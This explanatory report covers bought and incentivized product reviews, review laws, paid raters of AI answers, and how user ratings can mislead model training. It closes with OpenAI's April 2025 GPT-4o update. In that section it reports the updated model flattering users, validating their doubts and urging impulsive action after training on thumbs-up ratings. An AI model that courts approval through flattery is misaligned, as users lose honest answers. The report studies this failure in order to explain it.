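For a study of Amazon by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, research assistants identified review buyers directly by joining Facebook groups where sellers asked for reviews. They recorded about 1,500 of these sellers' products between October 2019 and June 2020. As with hotels and restaurants, well-known brands were almost absent, but the sellers' reputations were not especially weak. Their products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Earlier, unobserved campaigns may have raised those ratings.

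### What happened after sellers bought reviews, and after they stopped

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, a product's weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not account for all of these increases.

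To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers who had begun recruiting reviewers around then gained few or no extra reviews, so their products served as a natural control group. There were 78 of these products, or 48 after the researchers matched them with similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times. The control products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, probably because sellers tend to buy reviews when sales are falling. Relative to them, the other products' sales rank improved by 31%, for a net improvement of about 16%.

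The 31% estimate is imprecise because there were so few control products, and the standard error implies a range from about 14% to 45%. The deletion also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The analysis adjusts for anything that affected all products in a given week, but not for shifts in demand towards particular kinds of product.

The gains did not last. In their short summary, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report that weekly ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after recruiting stopped. Sales also began to fall. Losing the bought five-star reviews should have returned ratings only to about 4.3, their level before recruiting. The share of one-star reviews also rose by 70%, and their text focused more on product quality.

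This evidence bears on an old dispute about whether bought reviews mislead buyers. In 2006 the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed that, under some conditions, good sellers would buy more reviews than bad ones, and the reviews would then work like advertising. Sellers of new products would have the best excuse for buying reviews, because their products have no reputation yet. But the rise in one-star reviews was particularly large for young products, and He and colleagues conclude that most of the sellers offered low-quality products and harmed consumers.

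This market violated Amazon's 2016 ban on incentivized reviews. In 2020, the researchers found about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they quickly reappeared. Amazon removed about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers were recruiting, compared with 23% on other products. These removals took more than 100 days on average, while most recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. Products kept most of their gains in search ranking for at least two months after recruiting ended. Sellers could therefore profit from reviews that Amazon later deleted.

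### Disclosure did not remove the inflation

Before the 2016 ban, Amazon allowed incentivized reviews if the reviewer disclosed the reward. Disclosure might encourage reviewers to be fair and help readers give their praise less weight. Park, Shin and Xie tested both possibilities on 5,273 products, each with at least one disclosed incentivized review by a top-ranked reviewer. They identified these reviews by phrases such as "received a free sample" and compared them with reviews tagged as verified purchases.

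The disclosed reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. Some of this gap could arise because sellers offered incentives for different products, so the researchers compared reviews of the same product, adjusting for the reviewer's rank and number of reviews and the review's date. The disclosed reviews were still 0.48 stars higher. The true inflation may be greater, because some verified reviewers may have hidden a payment.

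Much of the 0.48-star difference may come from the choice of reviewers. Active reviewers said in interviews that sellers approach people whose past incentivized reviews were favourable. Among 620 top-ranked reviewers who had written both kinds of review, the same person gave an average of 0.17 stars more with an incentive. Inviting only generous raters works like the selective requests in the earlier chatbot example.

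Ratings were inflated most for the lowest-quality products, where inflation could do the most harm. The researchers had quality scores for 105 appliances and electronic products from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products. Their estimates imply that ratings were inflated by about 0.49 stars for the lowest-scoring products in a category and 0.12 stars for the highest-scoring.

Readers did not discount the praise enough to cancel its effect on sales. After the ban, Amazon took months to delete existing incentivized reviews, and 35% of those in the sample were still online in March 2017. Sales rank worsened by 9.1% for products that had lost at least one, relative to products that had lost none. The loss was about 5% greater for products whose average rating had fallen further, which suggests that the inflated ratings themselves had been raising sales. But these products may also have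 lost more reviews, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of lower ratings from the effect of losing reviews.

A second comparison used Amazon's British site, which kept its old policy until November 22, 2016. Sales of the same products fell on the American site relative to the British one. Their sales rank worsened by an estimated 26%, but with a wide margin of error.

Buyers also seem to have been happier without the incentivized reviews. One-star verified reviews fell by 4.3% on products that had lost incentivized reviews. Park, Shin and Xie take this as a sign that the inflated ratings had led people to buy products that disappointed them. Zhao found a similar effect on organic ratings, but attributed it to annoyance at the disclosure.

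Disclosure may have failed partly because it appeared in the text of a review, while the star rating went into an average. Disclosed incentivized reviews made up 37% of the sample. At that share, inflating each of them by 0.48 stars raises a plain average by about 0.18 stars, and a shopper who looks only at the average never sees the disclosures. An AI leaderboard has the same weakness, and its votes have no text where an incentive could be disclosed.

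Across 432 appliances and electronic products, ratings from Amazon's Vine programme were not measurably different from verified ratings of the same product, even for low-quality products. Amazon invites Vine reviewers itself and has little to gain from inflating any one product's ratings. On this evidence, who gives the reward matters more than whether the reviewer discloses it.

### What the laws ban

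The strictest rule on rewards tied to sentiment is the US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), 16 CFR Part 465, which took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews. Section 465.4, *Buying positive or negative consumer reviews*, separately bans any incentive "conditioned expressly or by implication" on a review "expressing a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative". A business can violate this section even if the review is sincere, and disclosing the incentive is no defence. The National Law Review explains that the ban applies to the business that pays, not to the customer who accepts the money.

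The American rule still lets a seller give a free product in return for a disclosed review, the practice that Park, Shin and Xie studied, as long as the seller doesn't require a particular sentiment. Repeatedly picking reviewers who rate generously might imply such a requirement, but no authority appears to have confirmed that interpretation.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on reviews took effect in April 2025, focuses on concealment. It bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, which are falsely presented as a person's genuine experience. It also bans reviews that hide that they were rewarded. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep both kinds out. The Act has no separate ban on rewards for positive reviews. If a customer openly accepts a discount for a five-star review and sincerely holds that opinion,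 the seller may be liable only under the Act's general provisions on unfair practices.

Since May 2022, an amendment to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders in the EU from submitting or commissioning "false consumer reviews or endorsements" to promote products. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. As in the UK, no provision deals specifically with rewards tied to a review's sentiment, but a trader who hides a payment may break the general ban on misleading consumers.

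| Law | Reward only for a favourable review | Same reward for any review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 16 CFR Part 465 | Banned, even if disclosed | Allowed, but hiding it may be deceptive | $53,088 per violation |
| UK: 2024 Act | Banned if hidden, or if the review is fake | Banned if hidden | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: amended directive | Banned if the review is false; may be misleading if hidden | May be misleading if hidden | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover there in some cross-border cases |

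### Enforcement has been light so far

The FTC's first public enforcement of its consumer review rule came on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The letters gave each company five business days to describe how it would comply, but they did not establish that any company had broken the law. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm KJK, lists some of the conduct behind the letters, including paying employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product.

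Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on May 11, 2026, the Department of Justice and the Illinois Attorney General sued Premium Home Service and its owner, alleging violations of the rule and other laws. The complaint seeks civil penalties, and Minnesota's Attorney General filed a similar suit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

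The FTC has also retreated in one case. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. In December 2025 it reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the settlement order, a step that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare.

In 2025, Amazon and Google both formally promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that they would do more against fake reviews. The regulator had begun investigating the two companies in 2021, under an earlier law.

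A large fine could deter sellers even if they rarely face one. Suppose a fake review for the $25 product, which costs $15 to make, brings in four extra sales. The seller earns $32 from those sales, or about $12.60 after paying for the review. A one in 4,200 chance of the maximum American penalty would cancel that profit on average. But the seller must believe the chance is real, and US authorities may struggle to collect from a seller abroad. Of the Amazon products whose sellers He could trace through US trademark records, 84% belonged to sellers in China.

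### Do these laws cover AI ratings?

None of these public cases concerns ratings of AI models, so what follows is interpretation.

It is unclear whether the FTC rule would cover a developer that pays people to vote for its model on Arena. The rule defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business, published on a site "dedicated in whole or in part to receiving and displaying such evaluations". Ratings count "regardless of whether they include any text or narrative", so lack of text doesn't rule out a vote. But a vote may not be an evaluation of a product, because Arena visitors compare two answers from unnamed models. A paid voter who has worked out which model is which comes closer to judging the product. Arena also may not display evaluations in the required sense, since it mainly shows a ranking calculated from votes and publishes only some of the votes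 themselves.

If a court treated votes as reviews, paying for votes in favour of one model would violate section 465.4 even if every voter sincerely preferred that model. If each vote were a separate violation, 50 bought votes could cost the developer up to $2.65 million. A site could still pay visitors the same amount whichever answer they chose, and unpaid fans could still campaign for a model, without violating that section. Managers at the developer could break the rule by voting, because it bans them from reviewing their company's products without disclosing the connection, and a vote gives them no way to disclose it.

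The British Act seems to fit a leaderboard more easily. It covers consumer reviews and information derived from them, which could include a ranking. If votes count as reviews, a commercial leaderboard would have to take reasonable steps to keep out fake ones. In the EU, the preamble to the 2019 amendment gives "likes" on social media as an example of endorsements, so a vote without text might qualify too. But the EU ban covers only false endorsements, which would include votes from fabricated accounts but perhaps not a paid vote from someone who really preferred the answer.

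A developer takes a clearer legal risk if it advertises a rank that it bought. The general US ban on deceptive advertising applies whether or not a vote counts as a review, and a claim such as "rated best by users" could mislead consumers if the company had paid for the votes. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which explain how the agency interprets that ban, treat fake positive reviews as endorsements when a business uses them to promote a product or service. The FTC's ban on fake reviews exempts websites that merely host other people's reviews, but a business that puts testimonials on its own site may be liable if they are false.

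Rewarded ratings inside a chatbot probably fall outside all three sets of review rules. Like labels from paid workers, they go privately to the developer, and shoppers don't see them before choosing a product. The developer could still break general advertising rules if it promoted a satisfaction score based on ratings it had paid for. If the ratings only train a model, consumer law offers little protection, and the developer must rely on its contracts with data vendors, its terms of use and its own checks.

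## What happens to the data when people are paid to judge AI answers?

Data vendors generally pay raters the same whichever answer they prefer, so the pay gives them no reason to favour a model. It can still affect the data by rewarding speed, by encouraging raters to guess what a checker wants, or by changing who does the judging. Payment alone isn't evidence of bias, and without it many people wouldn't read two long answers closely.

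### What each pay scheme rewards

Some crowdwork sites pay a few cents for each accepted task. If a comparison pays 10 cents, a worker who spends two minutes reading both answers earns $3 an hour, while one who clicks after ten seconds earns $36, as long as the site accepts the work. Sites can catch some careless workers by mixing in test questions with known answers.

Workers paid by the hour don't earn more by working faster, but they can still save effort by skimming, and they have a reason to please whoever assigns more hours. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays by the hour for tasks such as grading the accuracy and grammar of AI outputs, according to Nieman Lab. Google relies on thousands of people to check its AI answers, according to a Guardian article that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Much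 of their work is judging whether an answer is safe, and a supervisor's opinion could influence that judgment.

A bonus for agreeing with other raters discourages random clicking but rewards guessing what they will say. Suppose a task pays 10 cents, plus 5 cents if the label matches another rater's. A rater prefers answer A but expects 70% of the others to choose B. An honest label earns 11.5 cents on average, while choosing B earns 13.5 cents. If everyone reasons this way, a true split of 70 to 30 becomes a recorded split of 100 to 0 because the minority stops reporting its opinion. Some other payment rules try to reward truthfulness instead.

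| Pay scheme | Gain from answering carelessly | Gain from guessing the expected answer | Gain from favouring one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | More tasks per hour | Fewer rejected tasks, if someone checks the answers | None |
| By the hour | Less effort for the same pay | A better chance of further work, if reviewers judge the answers | None, unless reviewers like that model's style |
| Bonus for agreement | More tasks per hour, but random clicks miss about half the bonuses | A larger share of the bonuses | None, unless other raters favour it too |
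| Credits for feedback | More credits per hour, if quality checks miss it | More credits for whatever the platform counts as quality | None from the platform |

None of these schemes pays raters to favour a model, but they leave raters open to outside offers to do so. The platform pays the same for either answer, so a rater with no strong preference loses nothing by accepting an extra cent to choose a particular one. Whoever makes the offer would still need a way for raters to recognise which answer to choose.

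Carelessness can also favour one side without any bribe. Let *p* be a model's true win rate against a rival, and *c* the share of comparisons in which the rater doesn't read the answers. If careless raters choose at random, the recorded win rate is

(1 − c)p + c/2

With *c* at 20%, a true win rate of 75% becomes 70%, and the model's lead shrinks from 191 Elo points to 147. Always clicking on the left-hand answer has the same effect on average, provided the site randomises the order. But suppose careless raters always choose the longer answer, and one model always writes it. Its recorded win rate is then

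(1 − c)p + c

If raters take a shortcut that always favors one model in 20% of comparisons, this has the same effect as buying those votes. A model that is only as good as its rival would win 60% of comparisons and appear 70 Elo points ahead. Careless labels are therefore harmless noise only if the raters' shortcut is unrelated to which model wrote the answer.

### Yupp paid ordinary users to compare answers

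Yupp opened in June 2025 with $33 million in seed funding. Users typed a prompt, saw answers from at least two of more than 500 models, and said which they preferred and why, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Yupp sold this feedback to AI companies and used it to rank models on its own leaderboard. Its lead investor, a16z crypto, described the product in *Investing in Yupp* as digitally signed "packets" of preference data, useful for evaluating models and for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

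Each prompt on Yupp cost 50 credits by default, according to Bankless' *Yupp*, and users could earn bonus credits by referring others. Users who gave feedback got a digital scratch card, usually worth 0 to 250 credits. A reporter tested the site for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* and found that 1,000 credits were worth $1 and that users could cash out at most $10 a day and $50 a month.

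As a rough estimate, if the average card paid 125 credits, the middle of the usual range, each comparison earned a user 75 credits, or 7.5 cents, after the cost of the prompt. A user who took two minutes over each comparison would have made $2.25 an hour, within the $1 to $5 that Tom's Guide estimated. A careless user who took 15 seconds would have reached the daily limit in about 33 minutes, if Yupp valued the feedback just as highly. Five such days would have used up the monthly limit, so one careless user could profit from about 670 comparisons a month.

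The limits applied to cash, however, and they made a second account more valuable, as did the joining bonus of 5,000 credits ($5) that one user describes in *Yupp.ai Review*. Someone with ten accounts could have collected ten joining bonuses, and perhaps referral credits, while their votes looked like the opinions of ten people. This motive for abuse does not show that anyone did it.

Yupp tried to pay for quality. SiliconANGLE reported that better feedback earned more credits, which should discourage careless clicking if the platform can recognise good feedback. The Tom's Guide reporter noticed that choosing more feedback options seemed to earn more credits, but a careless user can tick extra boxes too. The payouts also varied so much that it was hard to tell what Yupp was rewarding. *Yupp.ai Review* complained that Yupp required users to be "responsible" over time without explaining what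 this meant.

Users tend to guess when the rules are unclear. The day after SiliconANGLE covered the launch, *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) was already telling people they could stand out as top contributors by giving rich, consistent feedback, trying many features and avoiding "mindless repetition". This advice doesn't favour a particular model, and users who followed it may have written more careful feedback. But a user who wants to look consistent might also stick to earlier verdicts after changing their mind.

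Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, acknowledged at the launch that feedback from one user "may or may not be reliable", but argued that combining data from millions of users creates powerful signals. Independent errors do partly cancel when feedback is combined, but errors from a shortcut that many users share, such as choosing the longer answer, do not. Yupp also recorded feedback on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The ledger could prove that nobody had later changed a vote, but not that the voter had read the answers.

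### Rewards can also change who judges, and what they ask

People who find $1 to $5 an hour worthwhile may differ from other chatbot users in age, income or country, and so may prefer different answers. Airbnb's coupon similarly attracted guests on tighter budgets. Unpaid feedback isn't neutral either. The French government runs an arena where people compare AI answers in French, and its team warns in *compar:IA* (2026) that self-selection, the user population and the mix of prompts all influence the preference data. The team therefore calls its leaderboard positions indicative, not definitive.

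On Yupp, the reward may have changed the mix of prompts. Tom's Guide advised readers to ask about coding, image generation or logic puzzles because these tended to earn more. If enough users followed this advice, models that were good at these tasks would have risen in the overall ranking, even if every vote was honest. The paid review site that let people choose their products had a similar problem, since its reviewers tended to choose products that already had high ratings.

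Yupp closed in March 2026, after attracting 1.3 million users and collecting millions of preferences a month, according to Failory. Yupp said that some AI laboratories had paid for its data but that it never found a strong enough market, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). The same article put Arena's annualised revenue from evaluation services at more than $100 million. Arena had built its audience by offering free access to models, so AI companies were willing to pay for ordinary users' judgments. Yupp's failure doesn't show whether its data were worse than Arena's.

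### Some raters have no preference to report

Even a careful rater may have no preference between two answers, and payment gives them a reason to choose one anyway. Offering the same pay for "no preference" would remove that pressure, although it would also give careless workers an easy option. Marking "no preference" carelessly would do less harm than choosing an answer carelessly, since a tie favours neither answer.

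Political scientists have studied this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the makers of AI training data have neglected it. They place labels on a spectrum, according to how much each reveals about what the rater values:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real opinion, and reveals nothing.
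- A constructed preference is an opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. It reveals something, but could change with the wording or context.
- A genuine preference is one that the rater actually holds, and reveals the most, although it may not be fully settled.

They treat measurement artifacts as a separate category. These labels reflect a fault in the process, such as the rater misunderstanding the task.

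Ghafouri and colleagues propose placing a label on the spectrum by checking the rater's consistency. They check whether the rater gives the same answer on another day or when the question is reworded, makes the same choice when the answers are reordered, and takes a similar position on other questions about the same value. Most preference datasets can't support these checks because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

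The researchers used two datasets to check whether people rated similar items consistently. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

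They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The rate across all pairs was only 20%, so the raters with the most pairs must have been more consistent than the rest. The median therefore probably overstates how inconsistent the dataset is.

In 44 cases in the PRISM data, someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers chose these cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to inconsistent repeat ratings, not to preference data in general.

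Raters scored pairs of PluriHarms prompts that meant the same thing, to test the effect of wording. In about 17% of 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version. The test used only three pairs of prompts, so a different three might have given a quite different figure.

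### Removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore raise the average harm rating, which would stay about the same if they were simply noisy. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

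The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, so the scale itself could produce part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, particularly when each prompt has few raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model. The 18.6% figure still shows that a developer's choice of which raters to exclude can affect what a model learns to treat as harmful.

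It would also be hard to screen out these raters when recruiting, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the inconsistency. Inattention didn't fully explain it either, since the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

The main experiments didn't vary payment, so they can't show whether it causes inconsistency. But they do suggest that consistency checks are a limited defence against paid praise. A rater who is paid to favour long answers, and consistently does so, will give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated later, reordered or reworded. The checks would classify that rater's labels as genuine preferences. Filtering out inconsistent raters could then raise the contamination rate by removing honest but uncertain people and keeping the one paid to favour long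 answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks will also pass someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

### Working conditions might shift many raters at once

Pay is part of a rater's working conditions, along with long hours, distressing material and insecure contracts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could change what raters prefer. They suggest that exhausted or distressed raters might favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance over answers that turn to practical help.

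Their model is simple. Let *p* be the probability that a rater in a normal state prefers the reassuring answer, *f* the share of labels from raters under strain, and *d* the amount by which strain raises that probability. The recorded preference is then

p + fd

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability of choosing one of two answers by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Buying 6% of the labels would have the same effect. In both cases, a larger dataset doesn't remove the shift, and training can enlarge it.

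Shared conditions would also make the dataset less informative than it looks, because people who work for the same vendor on the same shifts may make similar errors. For groups of *n* workers whose judgments have a correlation of *r* within each group, the number of labels must be divided by

1 + (n − 1)r

to get the equivalent number of independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so one label each from 1,000 workers carries about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. Checking that raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, since the strain would push them in the same direction. Nor would testing the reward model on labels held back from training, if the same workforce had produced them.

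Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such an effect. Their percentages and correlations are illustrations, and most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers. Only one of their five predictions directly concerns raters. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer unconditional reassurance. Testing this would require private records from AI companies or their vendors.

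The other predictions are about how trained models behave. The researchers plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from three different stages of training. The pilot would test whether their measures of reassuring language are reliable and can distinguish between models and types of prompt. Even a positive result wouldn't show that strained raters had caused the differences.

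### Fraud can hide who, or what, made the judgment

We have assumed so far that the person being paid also makes the judgment. A worker might instead lend an account to someone else, run several accounts or have a chatbot do the task.

These kinds of fraud would affect the labels differently. If several people share one account, their differing tastes will look like one person's inconsistency, and a consistency check might remove honest labels. One person running several accounts will produce labels that agree unusually well, so a vendor that pays for agreement would reward the fraud.

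Chatbot use is harder to detect. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on one Amazon Mechanical Turk text-summarising task had used a language model. The figure may not apply to choosing between two answers, which takes only a click, but many rating tasks also ask for a written reason. A chatbot can write one in seconds, which makes careless work look careful and could earn the worker a bonus on any platform that rewards detailed feedback.

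When workers get their labels from a chatbot, the developer pays for independent human judgment and gets a model's preferences instead, which is harmful even if the labels are good. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when a model acts as judge, features of its style can enter the labels and pass to the next model. If many workers consult the same chatbot, its preferences will look like a consensus among people.

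Most of these workers would have no interest in which model wins, so their fraud differs from a campaign to promote one. It can still favour a model, for example if the chatbot tends to pick answers that resemble its own. People who can trace labels to accounts are the most likely to notice, but buyers can't always do this. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) reports that Rapidata, a platform that collects votes on pairs of images, records each voter's country and language and assigns a reliability score, but keeps no identifier for the voter. Without one, buyers can't count how many votes came from the same person or check whether that person's answers were consistent, so they have to trust the platform's score.

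### Most results on product reviews remain untested on AI raters

The dining-hall experiment showed that expecting a reward made reviews warmer. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report a comparable experiment that randomly assigns which AI raters expect payment. The prediction that a good mood cancels out in votes between two answers therefore rests only on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the amounts on Yupp's scratch cards were largely random, Yupp could have partly tested this prediction by comparing the same user's votes after large and small payouts.

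In the Airbnb experiment, a reward brought in more reviews and changed who wrote them. Yupp's growth is consistent with the increase in reviews, but there was no unpaid version of Yupp for comparison, and free access to expensive models also attracted users. It is unknown whether Yupp's paid users had different tastes from unpaid voters. The evidence that rewards produce fuller text in AI feedback is also weak, because it is only one reporter's impression that more detail earned more credits.

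Two other findings about incentives were not tested in these studies of AI raters. On eBay, rebates from sellers led to more positive feedback, but none of the studies tested whether raters favour a developer they know is paying them. Research on reviews also found that people who had received incentives wrote shorter and more positive reviews when they were later unpaid. Testing for a similar effect in AI raters would require following them after payments stop and comparing their later votes with those of people who were never paid.

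## How can ratings requested from ordinary users mislead a model in training?

Ratings from ordinary users can mislead a model in training, even though most people who rate a chatbot's answers get nothing for it and say what they think. Few users rate anything, and the company influences which ones do. People also approve of some answers that are bad for them, and training on their approval makes those answers more common.

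### How companies ask, and who answers

Chatbots collect most of their explicit feedback through buttons. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe ChatGPT's buttons as of May 2023. Users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. If they asked for a second answer, they could rate it as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this design encourages quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users. OpenAI did offer prizes of $500 in credits in a late 2022 competition, but it wanted reports of risks and harms rather than praise.

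Other products interrupt users to ask which answer they prefer. Google's *Feedback* policy says that users of AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models, "might occasionally see" two answers side by side and a request to pick one. The policy says that feedback is voluntary but does not explain what triggers the request.

Few users respond to requests for ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022, and 31% of its users gave at least one rating, but they rated only about 5% of its messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

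Users who respond to rating requests are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). Most users don't respond, and they may be quite content. When crowdworkers judged a sample of BlenderBot messages that nobody had rated, they called 82.5% of them good. They approved of messages that users had liked more often than they approved of these unrated ones, and of disliked messages much less often, so the ratings did carry information. A thumbs-up can therefore be a fair sign that a message is good, even when the average rating is a poor measure of what users think.

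### Asking at a good moment

In the earlier chatbot example, everyone whom the company asked gave a rating. In practice, satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, which can move the average further. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, *a* the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and *b* the probability that a dissatisfied one does. If everyone rates honestly, the recorded share of thumbs-up is

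sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then 33% of the ratings are positive. The company then adds a pop-up that asks for a rating whenever a user types "thanks", which raises the response rate among satisfied users to 6%. The share of positive ratings rises to 75%, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

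A comparison between models can be unfair even if the same rule applies to all of them. If the pop-up follows every "thanks", a model that users thank more often also triggers more pop-ups, so a chatty, agreeable model could beat a more useful one.

The evidence from AI products supports only part of this. When Meta trained a model on the hearts that users gave its chatbot, Han and colleagues found that users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. So timing matters, but those users chose the moment themselves, and Meta did not test what happens when a company chooses it. The rest is inferred from product reviews, where Airbnb's coupon changed the average rating by changing who wrote reviews. It is reasonable to expect well-timed requests to raise a chatbot's score too, but the review studies don't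 show by how much.

A company can try to correct for who responds. In simulations, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* varied the strength of the selection bias and found that the plain average missed the chatbot's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. But the correction relied on prior knowledge of how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outnumber thumbs-up ratings. A new pop-up would change both figures, so the company would have to estimate them again.

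A reward model that treats every unrated answer as a failure will learn which answers prompt people to leave a rating, as well as which ones they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about passive signals such as copying, since a satisfied user may have no reason to copy an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a model is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

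OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

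OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.7w

The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below 25%. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal, which still has most of the weight.

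OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of people and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update.

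The A/B tests were a weak check on sycophancy because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained on. A model that had become better at pleasing people would do well on these tests, whether or not its answers had improved. The testers were a more independent source, although OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

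The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

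Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares more about whether people do what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that it also tracks whether they come back. However, return visits may not be a fully independent check. At Meta, new users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model trained to please could score well on both hearts and return visits.

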